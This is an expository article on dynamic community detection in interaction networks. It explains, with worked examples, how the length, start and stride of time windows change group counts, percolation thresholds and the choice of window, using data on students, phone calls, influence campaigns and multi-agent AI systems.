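# Counting groups that form, merge, split and dissolve: time-varying boundaries in interaction networks

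## What it means to count groups that change

Many systems consist of units that group together for a while and then regroup. People meet over lunch and return to their desks, fish leave one school for another, and AI agents exchange messages for an hour and then switch partners. Network scientists represent such systems as nodes joined by links, and they call the search for these shifting groups dynamic community detection. The number of groups they find depends heavily on how long a period each snapshot of the network covers. A one-minute snapshot of an office yields different groups from a one-month snapshot of the same office, and both groupings are valid.

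The same difficulty arises with AI systems in which many language models (programs that generate text and can act through software tools) send messages to one another. Some of those models may work together so closely that it makes sense to treat them as one agent. Counting the agents in such a system therefore requires deciding which models belong together, and during what period.

### Units, snapshots and groups

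A unit is the lowest-level thing in the data, such as one person, one fish or one run of an AI agent, and each unit is a node of the network. An interaction record is a list of time-stamped contacts between units, not yet sorted into periods. These records can be long even for small populations. One from a primary school holds more than 77,000 interactions among 242 people in two days (Cazabet and Rossetti, 2019, *Challenges in Community Discovery on Temporal Networks*).

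*Community Discovery in Dynamic Networks* (Rossetti and Cazabet, 2017), a survey of the field, separates networks of lasting relations, such as friendship or shared employment, from networks of brief interactions, such as phone calls and emails. A network of relations has a definite state at any moment, which an analyst can study with ordinary tools. A network of interactions has no such state, because at any given second almost nobody is in contact with anybody. Analysts therefore usually choose a window of time and pool every contact inside it into one network, called a snapshot. Each window has a length, and a series of windows also has a stride, which is the time from the start of one window to the start of the next, and a placement, which is when the first window starts.

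Within a snapshot, a component is a set of units connected by contacts, either directly or through other units. If A writes to B and B writes to C, then A, B and C form one component even though A and C never wrote to each other. A unit with no contacts is a component of one. A group, more often called a "community" in the literature, is a set of two or more units that some method places together. The simplest method treats every component of two or more units as a group. Other methods divide a large component into denser parts, and some allow a unit to belong to several groups at once. There is no agreed standard for a good group. Cazabet and Rossetti define a community as a set of nodes with whatever structural features the chosen detection method looks for.

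### A log of twelve messages

This invented example illustrates the vocabulary. Six AI agents, A to F, exchange one message a minute for twelve minutes.

| Minute | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair in contact | A–B | D–E | B–C | E–F | A–C | D–F | C–D | A–B | C–D | E–F | A–B | E–F |

For the first six minutes, A, B and C write only among themselves, each pair once, and D, E and F do the same. C and D make contact at minute 7, and from then on they write only to each other, as do A and B, and E and F. The two trios have become three pairs. All six agents are active in both halves of the log, and only who writes to whom has changed.

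The log is easy to interpret because it is short enough for a reader to see the right place to divide it, between minutes 6 and 7, even though nothing in the log marks that place. With a million contacts and no clean break, an analyst needs a rule for choosing where to divide the log.

### Six things that can happen to a group

A standard list of changes goes back to Palla, Barabási and Vicsek (2007), in *Quantifying social group evolution*, who followed groups among more than 4 million mobile phone users and more than 30,000 authors of physics papers. The list has six group events:

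- Birth: a group appears that was not there before.
- Growth: a group gains members.
- Shrinkage, or contraction: a group loses some of its members but not all.
- Merge: two or more groups become one.
- Split: one group becomes two or more.
- Death: a group disappears, and its former members no longer belong to it.

Later writers added continuation, in which nothing changes, and resurgence, in which a group vanishes and then returns intact, as a seasonal club might. *Generating temporal networks with the Ascona model* (2025) still treats the events on the original list as the patterns that a generator of artificial networks should be able to produce.

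All of these events except birth and death involve a claim about identity. Saying that a group grew, for example, means claiming that the larger group on Tuesday is the same group as the smaller one on Monday. Rossetti and Cazabet compare the problem to the ship of Theseus, whose planks the Athenians replaced one by one, and conclude that any answer is "necessarily arbitrary". Shared membership fails as a criterion over long periods. Palla and colleagues found that small groups last longest when their members stay the same, whereas large groups last longest when their members keep changing, until practically everyone has been replaced. In one small group of co-authors, three physicists held the group together for 52 months. A large group can be like a school, which can still be the same school when none of its first pupils or teachers remain.

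Even the twelve-message log can be described in more than one way. The trio of A, B and C loses C, and the trio of D, E and F loses D. One analyst might record two shrinkages and the birth of the pair C–D. Another, who counts a lone agent as a fragment, might record two splits and then a merge of the fragments. Failla, Cazabet and colleagues (2024), in *Describing group evolution in temporal data using multi-faceted events*, argue that most real changes mix several types of event, and that the label also depends on whether the analyst looks forward or backward in time. An analyst looking forward from the first trio sees most of its members stay together, while one looking back from C–D sees members drawn equally from two groups, as expected in a merge.

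Failla and colleagues also object that the word "death" covers both a group whose members have all left the system and one whose members have dispersed into other groups. For AI agents, that is the difference between shutting a team down and reassigning it. A group may also seem to have died when nothing has happened to it. *Modularity-based approach for tracking communities in dynamic social networks* (2023) points out that a community may be missing from some snapshots because its members were quiet or because of the length of time each snapshot covers. A team that talks every twenty minutes will seem to die and revive all day if each snapshot covers five minutes.

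### Three different counts

"How many groups are there?" can be a question about one time window, the typical window, or the whole record. These questions are easy to confuse because they all have the same answer when a system never changes.

The number of groups present in one time window describes only that window. The average per window describes the usual level of activity, and it need not match the count in any window. If a record has two groups for half its length and three for the other half, the average is two and a half. The number of distinct groups ever seen describes the whole record, and it can keep rising while the other two stay flat. For example, an office with ten meetings going on at any hour will have held thousands by the end of the year.

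Only the count of distinct groups requires deciding whether a later group is the same as an earlier one. In the twelve-message log, the two trios and three pairs count as five groups if every pair is new. They count as three if A–B continues the first trio and E–F continues the second, since only C–D is then new.

In real data, the number of meetings can be much larger than the number of distinct groups. Sekara, Stopczynski and Lehmann (2015), in *Fundamental structures of dynamic social networks*, studied 814 university students whose phones scanned for nearby phones by Bluetooth every five minutes. They took the components in each five-minute slice and linked similar components in nearby slices into "gatherings", each representing a single meeting that people could join or leave. They found 23,067 gatherings of three or more people that lasted at least four slices. Many were repeat meetings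 of the same people, and matching gatherings by who attended and for how long left 7,320 distinct communities. They handled pairs separately and found 34,996 meetings between 4,844 distinct pairs.

Either 23,067 or 7,320 could be reported as "the number of groups" in this population, but both far exceed the number present at any one time. Each student belongs to only one component per slice, so 814 students can form at most 271 groups of three or more at once.

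### What counts as a contact, and for how long

All of this depends on two earlier choices: what to treat as an interaction, and the span of time over which to pool interactions.

The two networks of Palla and colleagues show how much the definition of a contact can matter. A phone call links two people, and a scientific paper links all its authors to one another, so a paper with six authors adds fifteen links. Partly for this reason, the phone network consists largely of single links, while the co-author network is full of dense clusters. The timing also differs, because a call records a relationship as it happens, whereas a paper records the end of a collaboration that may have lasted a long time.

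Bluetooth sensors detect phones within about ten metres, so they would record a contact between strangers at neighbouring café tables. Sekara and colleagues acknowledge that people in close proximity do not always interact.

AI agents can affect each other in ways that a message log doesn't capture. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), language-model agents with limited lifespans create text objects that outlast them, and later agents read and build on these. An analyst has to decide whether reading such a text counts as contact with its author, who may no longer exist. A smaller decision is whether a post on a public feed links its author to everyone who could have seen it, to those who replied, or to nobody.

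Studies differ widely in the length of time over which they pool interactions. Sekara and colleagues used five-minute windows. Palla and colleagues pooled phone calls over two weeks and papers by the month. *TerraLingua* pools several kinds of contact, each with a fixed weight, over an entire run, so one community can include agents whose lifespans never overlapped.

An experiment with AI agents shows why the length of the time window matters. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let fifty agents with memories and assigned personas communicate freely through a public feed, private messages and shared workspaces. They ran the same world ten times and recorded contacts in hourly windows. In every run, broad early contact narrowed to a few lasting pairs. A pair in ordinary contact had a 0.565 probability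 of falling silent at the next hourly step, so a day-long window would show many pairs as connected long after they had gone silent.

The window length also affects which pairs count as lasting. Alisch and colleagues define a lasting pair as one in contact for at least seven consecutive hourly windows. With five-minute windows, the same rule would count a pair as lasting after 35 minutes of steady contact. Short windows tend to break groups apart, and long ones tend to run them together. Software does not warn users about a bad choice. Cazabet and Rossetti note that a standard method will run on email divided into one-hour windows, but the groups it finds will be inconsistent because email communities do not persist on that scale.

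### Why a group is not yet an individual

Even if the analyst makes both choices sensibly, the resulting groups are only sets of units in contact. For counting agents, an individual is a group that also passes a stated test of holding together.

Chance alone can produce convincing groups. Sekara and colleagues built a model in which points wander at random and a link joins any two that come close. With reasonable settings, it produced components much like real gatherings, with a broadly similar spread of sizes and lifetimes over a day. However, it could not produce the same gathering twice.

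They also checked more directly by measuring how often, once two people in a set of three were together, the third arrived within the hour. This happened less than 10% of the time for trios picked only because contacts connected them on some day, and close to 50% of the time for cores, meaning the people who attend most of a recurring gathering. Being connected in a daily snapshot was therefore weak evidence that three people form a unit. The test left out school hours, when a timetable would have brought people together anyway, and it used a month of data that had not been used to find the cores.

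In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) argue that methods for dividing a network into modules usually work on a static structure, whereas an individual needs a history and some way of staying stable. They propose that a genuine individual, unlike a "spurious aggregation", carries information from its own past into its future. They treat this as a matter of degree and allow individuals to contain other individuals, as a body contains cells. This complicates any count, since a body and each of its cells may all qualify.

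Contact may not be necessary either. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, asked when a set of language-model agents is an integrated collective rather than a mere collection. In the main experiments, groups of ten agents had to guess numbers that added up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate or see each other's guesses, and did not know how many others there were. After each round they learned only whether the total was too high or too low. A message log of this game would be empty, and a count of components would return ten separate agents. Yet Riedl found that the agents' guesses taken together carried information about the future that no single agent's guesses did. Stable, goal-directed teamwork appeared only when each agent had a persona and an instruction to think about what the others might do. The shared feedback helps explain these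 results, because it let the agents' guesses affect one another in a way that a message log would not record.

### The order of the work

An analysis starts with the interaction record and the rule for what goes into it, followed by a time window, a method for finding groups and a method for tracking them over time. Rossetti and Cazabet sort the methods for finding and tracking groups into three families: instant-optimal, temporal trade-off and cross-time. Tests of individuality come next, since they need candidate groups. The number of agents in a multi-agent AI system comes last, and how much it means depends on how much it would change if the earlier choices were different.

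## How the length of the time window changes the number of groups

A longer window can raise or lower the number of groups, depending on whether the count includes units with no contacts, where the window starts, and how often the units are in touch. A reader can check all of this by hand using the log of twelve messages among six AI agents.

### The twelve-message log at five window lengths

Suppose an analyst cuts the log into adjacent windows of equal length, treats every component of two or more agents as a group, and averages the counts over the windows.

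| Window length (minutes) | Number of windows | Mean components, lone agents included | Mean groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A one-minute window holds one message, so it contains one pair and four lone agents. A two-minute window always holds messages between two separate pairs, which leaves two agents alone. At three minutes, messages begin to form chains. Minutes 1 to 3 contain A–B and B–C, which make a trio, and D–E, which leaves only F alone. The two six-minute windows happen to fall on either side of the break between minutes 6 and 7, so one contains the two trios and the other contains the three pairs.

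The twelve-minute window puts all six agents into one component, because the later messages between C and D connect the two earlier trios. This is misleading because no chain of messages could have carried anything from A or B to E or F, or in the other direction. By the time C first wrote to D, C had stopped writing to A and B, and D had stopped writing to E and F.

### Why components can only fall while groups can rise

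If the list of units is fixed, extending a time window at either end never increases the number of components, with lone units included. The longer window keeps every contact in the original and can only add more. When the new contacts are added one at a time, a contact between two units in the same component leaves the number unchanged. A contact between units in different components joins the two, as Ben-Naim and Krapivsky describe in *Kinetic Theory of Random Graphs*, and lowers the number by exactly one.

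The proof requires the longer window to contain the shorter one, so it covers averages over adjacent windows only when each long window consists of whole short ones, as a six-minute window consists of two three-minute windows. Four-minute windows do not fit evenly into six-minute windows, and the pattern fails in this log. The three four-minute windows contain 2, 2 and 3 components, an average of 2.33, which is lower than the 2.5 for six-minute windows. The middle one, from minute 5 to minute 8, spans the break and mixes the trios with the pairs.

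The number of groups behaves differently because it equals the number of components minus the number of lone units, and both of these fall as contacts accumulate. What an added contact does to the number of groups depends on the two units it joins:

- Two lone units become a new group, and the count rises by one.
- A lone unit joins an existing group, and the count stays the same.
- Two groups merge, and the count falls by one.
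- Two members of the same group make contact again, and the count stays the same.

Lengthening the window raises the number of groups as long as lone units pair up more often than existing groups merge. In the log, going from one-minute to two-minute windows only pairs up lone agents, so the average number of groups doubles from 1 to 2.

The same rise and fall appears in the simplest model of a network, in which links form at random between any two units. Krapivsky (2023), in *Simple evolving random graphs*, gives the two formulas needed to locate the peak. Let t be the average number of partners per unit. While t is at most 1, a large network has 1 − t/2 components per unit, and a fraction e^(−t) of the units are alone. Subtracting one from the other gives the number of groups per unit:

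groups per unit = 1 − t/2 − e^(−t)

The slope of this expression is e^(−t) − 1/2, which is zero when t = ln 2, or about 0.69. At that point half the units are still alone, and a network of 1,000 units has about 153 groups. Further contacts reduce the number of groups.

### Where the window starts

Windows of the same length can also give different counts. A six-minute window has seven possible positions in the log:

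| Minutes covered | 1–6 | 2–7 | 3–8 | 4–9 | 5–10 | 6–11 | 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The window over minutes 4 to 9 contains one group, because the links E–F, A–C, D–F, C–D and A–B connect all six agents. The windows over minutes 1 to 6 and 7 to 12 contain two and three groups, respectively. The average count also depends on the stride, which is how far the window moves at each step. A six-minute stride gives an average of 2.5 groups, while a one-minute stride gives about 1.6, because most of the extra windows include minutes from both sides of the break.

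### The threshold at which one component spans the network

In a large network, many components can give way to one dominant component over a narrow range of window lengths, a change physicists call percolation. De Meijere, Karsai and Iñiguez (2026), in *Universal time scales linking structure and dynamics in temporal networks*, worked out where this range lies. In their model, each unit has a fixed set of possible partners, and each pair makes contact at random times, independently of all other pairs. A pair is active in a window if it makes contact at least once. Below a critical window length, every component is small compared with the network, while above it, one component contains a substantial share of all units, however large the network is.

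The critical length depends on whether chains of contact die out. A chain soon stops if a unit reached through an active link has, on average, less than one other active link, and can keep growing if it has more than one. Such a unit has, on average, (⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)/⟨k⟩ further possible partners, where k is a unit's number of possible partners and the angle brackets denote averages over all units. The critical length is the window length at which this number, multiplied by the probability that a pair is active, equals one.

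An invented example gives a sense of the scale. Suppose contacts happen at random with a mean gap τ of 60 minutes between successive contacts of the same pair, and units have 10 possible partners on average, with the links between possible partners themselves placed at random. In a window of length η, the probability that a pair is active is 1 − exp(−η/τ). For randomly placed links, the number of further possible partners is also 10 on average, so the threshold comes when a tenth of pairs are active:

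1 − exp(−η/60) = 0.1, which gives η = −60 × ln 0.9 ≈ 6.3 minutes

A window of less than seven minutes is therefore enough to start joining the population together, even though any given pair is in touch only about once an hour. Krapivsky's formulas give approximate figures for how a population of 1,000 changes as the window lengthens. The formulas are exact only for very large networks.

| Window length (minutes) | Average active partners | Lone units | Groups of two or more | Share of units in the spanning component |
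|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 848 | 70 | none |
| 4.3 | 0.69 | 501 | 153 | none |
| 6.3 | 1.0 | 369 | 133 | about to appear |
| 9 | 1.4 | 248 | 77 | 51% |
| 42 | 5.0 | 7 | 1 | 99% |

The number of groups peaks at a window length of about 4.3 minutes, before the threshold. Extending the window by less than three minutes past the threshold is enough for the spanning component to include half the population. Five and ten minutes are both ordinary window lengths, but here a five-minute window gives about 150 small groups, while a ten-minute window gives about 60 small groups and one group containing 60% of the units.

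The threshold is lower if some units have many more possible partners than others. Suppose half the units have 2 possible partners and half have 18. The average is still 10, but the threshold drops to about 4 minutes, because a link is more likely to lead to a unit with 18 possible partners, which can then link to many others.

The threshold is blurred in small populations. Krapivsky gives the width of the blurred region, measured in average number of partners per unit, as roughly N^(−1/3) for N units. With 1,000 units in the example, the change is spread over windows of about 5.7 to 7 minutes. With fifty units, the range widens to about 4.5 to 8 minutes, and in any single record the dominant component could appear anywhere in that range.

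*Temporal percolation in activity driven networks* (2013) examines how long contacts must accumulate before a giant component first appears. This threshold also matters regardless of how snapshots are drawn, because a process that lasts for less time, such as a rumour that people stop repeating after a few minutes, cannot reach a sizeable share of the network.

It is less certain how well the model describes real groups. It treats pairs as independent, so a short window in the model looks like a long window with links deleted at random. Sekara and colleagues made nearly this comparison with Bluetooth data on students, and found that short time slices looked strikingly different from random subsamples of the daily network of the same size. People who meet are usually all near one another at once, so most of their contacts are within their own gathering. Gatherings therefore stay separate in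 slices too short for membership to change. Over a day, people move between gatherings, and the pooled network becomes what Sekara and colleagues call a "hairball", in which communities have more external links than internal ones.

### The window length at which ties change most

De Meijere and colleagues also looked for the window length at which pairs most often switch between active and inactive from one window to the next. In the example, the probability that a pair is inactive in a window of length η is x = exp(−η/τ). With adjacent windows and random contact, the probability that a pair is inactive in one window and active in the next is x(1 − x). This is close to zero for very short windows, when nearly every pair stays inactive, and for very long ones, when nearly every pair stays active. It reaches its maximum of one quarter when x is one half, which gives a window length of η = τ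 ln 2, or about 42 minutes.

Overlapping windows move the peak somewhat. If each window shares a fraction ν of its length with the one before, the peak is at τ × ln(2 − ν)/(1 − ν). This is about 49 minutes when windows overlap by half, and approaches the full hour as ν approaches 1.

The last row of the table above shows that with a 42-minute window, ties between pairs change as much as they ever will, yet 99% of units are in one component. An analyst who chose this window to capture change and then counted components would find one enormous group in every snapshot. To find smaller groups, the analyst would need a method that divides a component into denser parts.

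De Meijere and colleagues found the same order in most real data. They assembled 39 records of emails, wall posts, Wikipedia edits, music listening, physical proximity and other activity. The records spanned 8.5 hours to 16.3 years and included 66 to about 179,000 nodes. In 37 of them, the network reached the spanning threshold before the point of greatest change. Because many records came from related sources, they repeated the calculation without each family of datasets in turn, and the share stayed between 92% and 95%. At a conference, the threshold was about 9 minutes and the point of greatest change about 48 minutes. In an office building, they were 5.1 and 9.2 hours.

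De Meijere and colleagues calculated these figures indirectly, by putting each record's gaps and numbers of partners into the formulas of their model, which assumes that pairs are independent. For one French primary school, they calculated that the point of greatest change was at about 42 minutes, but when they measured the switches directly, it was at about 1.7 hours. They also removed every pair with fewer than ten contacts before the analysis. Restoring those pairs could only make the spanning component appear at a shorter window, since extra contacts never add components.

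### Bursty contact

Real contact tends to be bursty, coming in flurries separated by long silences. De Meijere and colleagues measure this by comparing the spread of the gaps with their average, on a scale where 0 is random timing and 1 is the most uneven timing possible. Their 39 records ranged from 0.08 to 0.93.

Burstiness lengthens both time scales even when the average rate of contact is unchanged. In the example with a mean gap of 60 minutes, the mean stays the same if nine gaps in ten last one minute and the tenth lasts 591 minutes. But the long gaps then take up 98.5% of the time, so a pair is much less likely to be active in a short window that opens at a random moment. The spanning threshold rises from about 6 minutes to about 51, and the point of greatest change from 42 minutes to nearly five hours. Two systems with the same number of messages per hour can therefore need very different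 windows to produce similar group counts.

In the real records, the point of greatest change moved to longer windows as burstiness increased, and further than the model predicted. De Meijere and colleagues attribute the extra shift to pairs that start or stop interacting during the record. In some datasets, the point of greatest change lay beyond the longest window the record could support, so they could report only a lower limit.

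Burstiness can also make a window's starting point matter, even when nobody's behaviour has changed. Moinet, Starnini and Pastor-Satorras (2016), in *Aging and percolation dynamics in a Non-Poissonian temporal network model*, studied a model in which all units start at the same moment and some silences are so long that the average gap is infinite. The longer the system has been running when a window opens, the more likely a unit is to be in the middle of a very long silence. The pooled network and its spanning threshold therefore depend on the window's start as well as its length. With random timing, the start makes no difference on average. If a record begins when its units first become active, later windows could show more lone units for this reason alone, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that groups were dissolving.

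### Group counts in fourteen influence campaigns

The most direct evidence on real group counts comes from research on covert influence campaigns. In *Setting the clock* (2026), Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi varied the window length in data from 14 campaigns and reported the average number of groups at each length. The data come from *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (2024), which combines accounts from known campaigns with control accounts so that researchers can test whether a detection method identifies the campaign accounts.

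They linked two accounts whenever both reposted the same post within the same window. They discarded accounts with no links, merged each window's network with the next one's, and used the standard Louvain algorithm to divide the result into densely linked groups. Because of this merging, a count for ten-second windows covers twenty seconds of activity. The table gives the average number of groups for five of the campaigns, using adjacent windows.

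| Campaign | 10 seconds | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 6 hours | 12 hours | 1 day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| armenia | 1.4 | 1.9 | 4.6 | 8.3 | 27.9 | 59.8 | 77.0 |
| china-1 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 12.9 | 38.2 | 188.9 | 352.6 | 576.0 |
| egypt_uae | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| catalonia | 1.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 18.1 | 68.6 | 106.3 | 101.0 |
| uae | 7.5 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 22.1 | 74.8 | 147.0 | 282.0 |

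In china-1, changing only the window length multiplied the number of groups by almost 200. The count rose with window length in nearly every campaign, and fell only between 12 hours and a day in catalonia and between 1 and 15 minutes in uae. Even with ten-second windows, every campaign averaged at least 1.0 groups, which suggests that the averages exclude windows in which the method found no groups. If so, counting those windows as zero would make the rise steeper.

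The number of groups can rise with window length, despite the proof that longer windows never add components, because the proof counts lone units and this method drops them. As the window lengthens, accounts that had been alone become linked and enter the count. In the armenia dataset, the average group stayed at about 0.3% of all accounts. Multiplying that by the number of groups suggests that groups included about 0.4% of accounts with ten-second windows and roughly a quarter with one-day windows. Most of the increase came from newly linked accounts forming groups of their own.

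When several accounts repost the same post within a window, they all become linked to one another, so a single post can create an entire group. A longer window includes more posts, which can add groups when separate sets of accounts repost them. Louvain can also keep two dense clusters apart after a few links have connected them, so the count does not have to collapse when a large component forms.

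A higher count did not mean the method had found more of the campaign's own groups. Panayiotou and colleagues measured precision, the fraction of a group's members that belonged to the known campaign, in windows where at least one group had a majority of campaign accounts. Precision was often very high in the shortest windows and generally fell as windows lengthened, because the groups came to include ordinary users who had reposted the same popular content. But almost none of the small windows in armenia and venezuela-1 contained a group made up mostly of campaign accounts, compared with more than 80% in egypt_uae and ghana_nigeria. A ten-second window can isolate accounts that act almost simultaneously but miss a campaign whose accounts take an hour to respond to one another.

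Panayiotou and colleagues compared adjacent windows with windows that overlapped by 50% and 80%, and found that stride had little effect on precision or on recall, which is the fraction of known campaign accounts that end up in some group. They conclude that adjacent windows are sufficient for this task and take less work to analyse, though they note that merging each window with the next may already provide much of the benefit of overlap. They gave group counts only for adjacent windows, so their test does not rule out the kind of shift seen in the twelve-message log, where a shorter stride lowered the average number of groups from 2.5 to 1.6.

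### Six months of phone calls

Different features of a network can also stabilize at different window lengths. In *Effects of time window size and placement*, Krings, Karsai and colleagues (2012) studied more than 170 million calls among 2.1 million customers of a Belgian mobile operator. They excluded anyone whose subscription changed during the six months, so customers joining or leaving could not explain the results. They tracked the links that make up groups but did not count the groups.

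People appeared in the network much sooner than the links between them. A window of about 30 days included 90% of the customers who appeared over the six months, but it took about 149 days to include 90% of the links, and new links were still appearing at the end. Some of these late links joined people who rarely call each other, and some were new relationships. Others were one-off calls, such as to a dentist or somebody selling a used car, which could not be distinguished from calls to friends in the data.

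The links that appeared first were the most useful for finding groups. Krings and colleagues measured clustering, which is how often two people who share a contact also call each other. It peaked at a window of about 9 days and declined in longer windows. People in close-knit circles call one another often, so their links appear first, and the weaker links that appear later tend to run between circles. A window of about a week therefore shows the beginnings of communities but misses many of the links inside them.

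Consecutive networks were most alike with a longer window of about 30 days. Krings and colleagues measured similarity as the number of links present in both networks divided by the number present in either. If every pair called at the same average rate, a longer window would always make consecutive networks more alike, because more pairs would be active in both. Similarity falls beyond 30 days because long windows also collect weak and one-off links, which are unlikely to appear in both networks. Since each measure gave a different length, Krings and colleagues described the search for a "correct" window as ill-posed.

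The placement of the window mattered at every scale they examined. They shuffled the times of all the calls to separate the effect of who called whom from the effect of the number of calls. The shuffling preserved the network's overall daily and weekly rhythm. The largest component grew more slowly than in the shuffled data when a window started on a weekend, especially a Sunday, and faster when it started on a weekday. People seem to call friends and relatives within the same circle at weekends, whereas their weekday calls more often connect separate circles. Holidays had a similar influence over longer periods. With two-week windows, consecutive networks became clearly less similar around Christmas.

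## Choosing the window

No window length suits every question, but an analyst can narrow the choice before counting any groups by considering which process the groups should capture and how fast it runs. A meeting forms and breaks up within hours, while a friendship may last for years, and both can appear in the same record. The speed of the process gives a rough range of window lengths. Windows shorter than this range hold too few contacts to show a group, and in longer ones, pooling hides changes in membership or the order of contacts. The analyst then repeats the count across the range and reports all the results.

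### Starting from the process

The student study by Sekara and colleagues shows how to choose a window when the process is well understood. They wanted to observe single meetings, so their windows had to be shorter than the time a gathering takes to change its members, but could not usefully be shorter than the phones' five-minute scanning interval. Between January and June 2014, they recorded 14.7 million detections among about 155,000 pairs of students.

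To check the choice, they measured the share of links that consecutive snapshots had in common. This share was highest for the shortest windows and fell sharply as windows lengthened. Ten-minute windows would have worked as well as five-minute ones, but hour-long windows already blurred separate gatherings together.

They set the 20-minute minimum for a gathering separately from the window length, and they filled in brief interruptions so that a trip to the bathroom would not end a meeting. An analyst who wants to ignore fleeting contacts can therefore keep a short window and add a minimum duration. Matching repeat gatherings produced 7,320 communities, which were mostly well defined. In 97.6% of them, the gap in attendance between regular and occasional members exceeded the average gap expected from random attendance by more than one standard deviation. That is a lenient threshold, but chance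 alone would not put nearly every community above it.

A five-minute window worked because people who are together can be detected at every scan. Phone calls leave no such continuous trace, and Krings and colleagues, using the same similarity measure, found that call networks were most alike with windows of about 30 days. *Fundamental Structures in Dynamic Communication Networks* (2019) presents gatherings as the basic structure of real-time communication among many people at once, and leaves five other classes of communication to be worked out.

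### A lower limit from the number of contacts

The simplest lower limit comes from the rate of contact. *Generating temporal networks with the Ascona model* gives the formula for a window that holds K new links on average, when new links appear at a rate λ:

window length = K / λ

Suppose 1,000 units make 20 contacts a minute in total. Each contact involves two units, so the window must hold 500 contacts for each unit to take part in one on average, which takes 25 minutes. Some contacts will repeat the same pair, so the snapshot will have fewer than 500 distinct links. If links have a duration, as phone calls do, those already in progress when the window opens also count towards K.

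The right value of K depends on the size of the groups. Three units need at least two links to form a component. In the log of twelve messages, no two-minute window shows either of the original trios, wherever it starts. The only trio that does appear is C, D and F, in minutes 6 and 7, and those three agents never worked as a trio.

### An upper limit from the order of contacts

Pooling contacts erases their order. In the log, A and B are in contact at minute 1 and B and C at minute 3, so something could pass from A through B to C, but not from C through B to A. A three-minute window shows both links and gives no sign of the direction. Léo, Crespelle and Fleury (2018), in *Non-Altering Time Scales for Aggregation of Dynamic Networks into Series of Graphs*, devised a way to find the window length beyond which this loss becomes serious. They call that length the saturation scale, and the procedure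 for finding it the occupancy method:

1. Cut the record into adjacent windows of equal length.
2. Find the chains of contact that lead from each unit to each other unit. A chain can use only one link per window, because the order inside a window is unknown. Keep only the chains that no quicker chain between the same two units could replace within the same period.
3. For each remaining chain, divide the number of links by the number of windows from its start to its end. This is its occupancy rate.
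4. Repeat for many window lengths, and find the length at which the occupancy rates are spread most evenly between 0 and 1.

With one-minute windows, the chain from A to C uses two links over three windows, so its occupancy rate is 2/3. With two-minute windows, the links fall in consecutive windows and the rate is 1. With three-minute windows, both links fall in the same window and the chain disappears.

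When windows are very short, most chains have no link in nearly all the windows they span, so the rates cluster near 0. When one window covers the whole record, every chain is a single link with a rate of 1. As the window lengthens between these extremes, the rates first spread out towards 1 and then pile up there. The pile-up is a warning sign because it means that nearly every unit has a link available in nearly every window, so many links that share a unit must fall in the same window, where their order is lost. To measure how even the spread is, Léo and colleagues plot the share of chains whose rate exceeds each value, and take the area between that curve and the straight line that a perfectly even spread would give. The saturation scale is the window length with the smallest area.

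They applied the method to four records:

| Record | People | Messages per person per day | Saturation scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails in a manufacturing company | 153 | 2.22 | 12 hours |
| Messages among students at UC Irvine | 1,509 | 0.66 | 18 hours |
| Emails at Enron | 150 | 0.29 | 78 hours |
| Facebook wall posts | 3,387 | 0.12 | 46 hours |

Busier networks tend to have shorter saturation scales, but the Facebook users had a shorter scale than the Enron staff despite being less active. More familiar statistics, such as link density and the size of the largest component, changed smoothly with window length, with no sign of a threshold.

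The saturation scale is a generous upper limit on window length. Léo and colleagues also counted the two-link chains that vanish because both links fall inside one window. In the Irvine data, half-hour windows lost 10% of these chains and 18-hour windows lost 48%. They consider this measure pessimistic, because a slightly later chain can often replace a lost one. At 18 hours, the surviving chains took, on average, less than one and a half times as long as in the original record. Still, they suggest that an analyst may prefer a window about a tenth of the saturation scale, or about two hours for Irvine.

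The twelve-message log is small enough to count by hand. It contains nine such chains.

| Window length (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-link chains lost, of nine | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 9 |

Six-minute windows lose fewer chains than four-minute ones because a boundary happens to fall at the break between minutes 6 and 7, which five chains cross.

When windows are longer than the saturation scale, a series of snapshots misrepresents who could have influenced whom, and how quickly. This matters if a group's members are supposed to pass information to one another, because the order of their contacts is then essential. The order is irrelevant if a group is simply a set of people who are often in touch. The method also ignores membership, so a team could form and dissolve well within the 18-hour window it allows for Irvine. Analysts who count components should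 also check the window length at which one component spans the network, since that may be the shorter limit.

The method treats contacts as instantaneous, so it would need adapting for phone calls or meetings. It can also smooth over short periods of intense activity. In artificial networks that alternated between busy and quiet periods, the saturation scale stayed close to the value for the busy periods until quiet periods took up 70% to 80% of the time, and then rose. An office that works 40 hours a week is quiet for 76% of the time, which is within that range.

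### Choosing by the quality of the groups

Another approach is to try many window lengths and keep the one that gives the clearest groups. The usual score is modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if links were placed at random while each unit kept its number of links.

Modularity is strongly biased towards short windows. A snapshot of ten separate pairs, with each pair treated as a group, scores 0.9 out of a maximum of 1, even if the pairs are chance encounters. Zhong, Ba and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Quantifying community evolution in temporal networks*, and also looked at three other measures: the share of units in the largest component, the number of links per unit, and a z-score. For the z-score, they rewired the links at random many times, found groups in each rewired network, and calculated how many standard deviations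 the real modularity lay above the random average. The ten pairs score no higher than the random average, because rewiring them only produces another ten pairs with the same modularity.

They chose windows of 10 days for emails at a European research institution, 40 days for trades in digital collectibles, 80 days each for a mathematics question-and-answer site and for citations among physics papers, and 160 days for links between Reddit forums. They judged these lengths from plots of the four measures, so another analyst could reasonably choose differently. Their preference for a large main component also favours long windows. This doesn't harm the method they used, which divides components into denser parts, but it would ruin a count of components.

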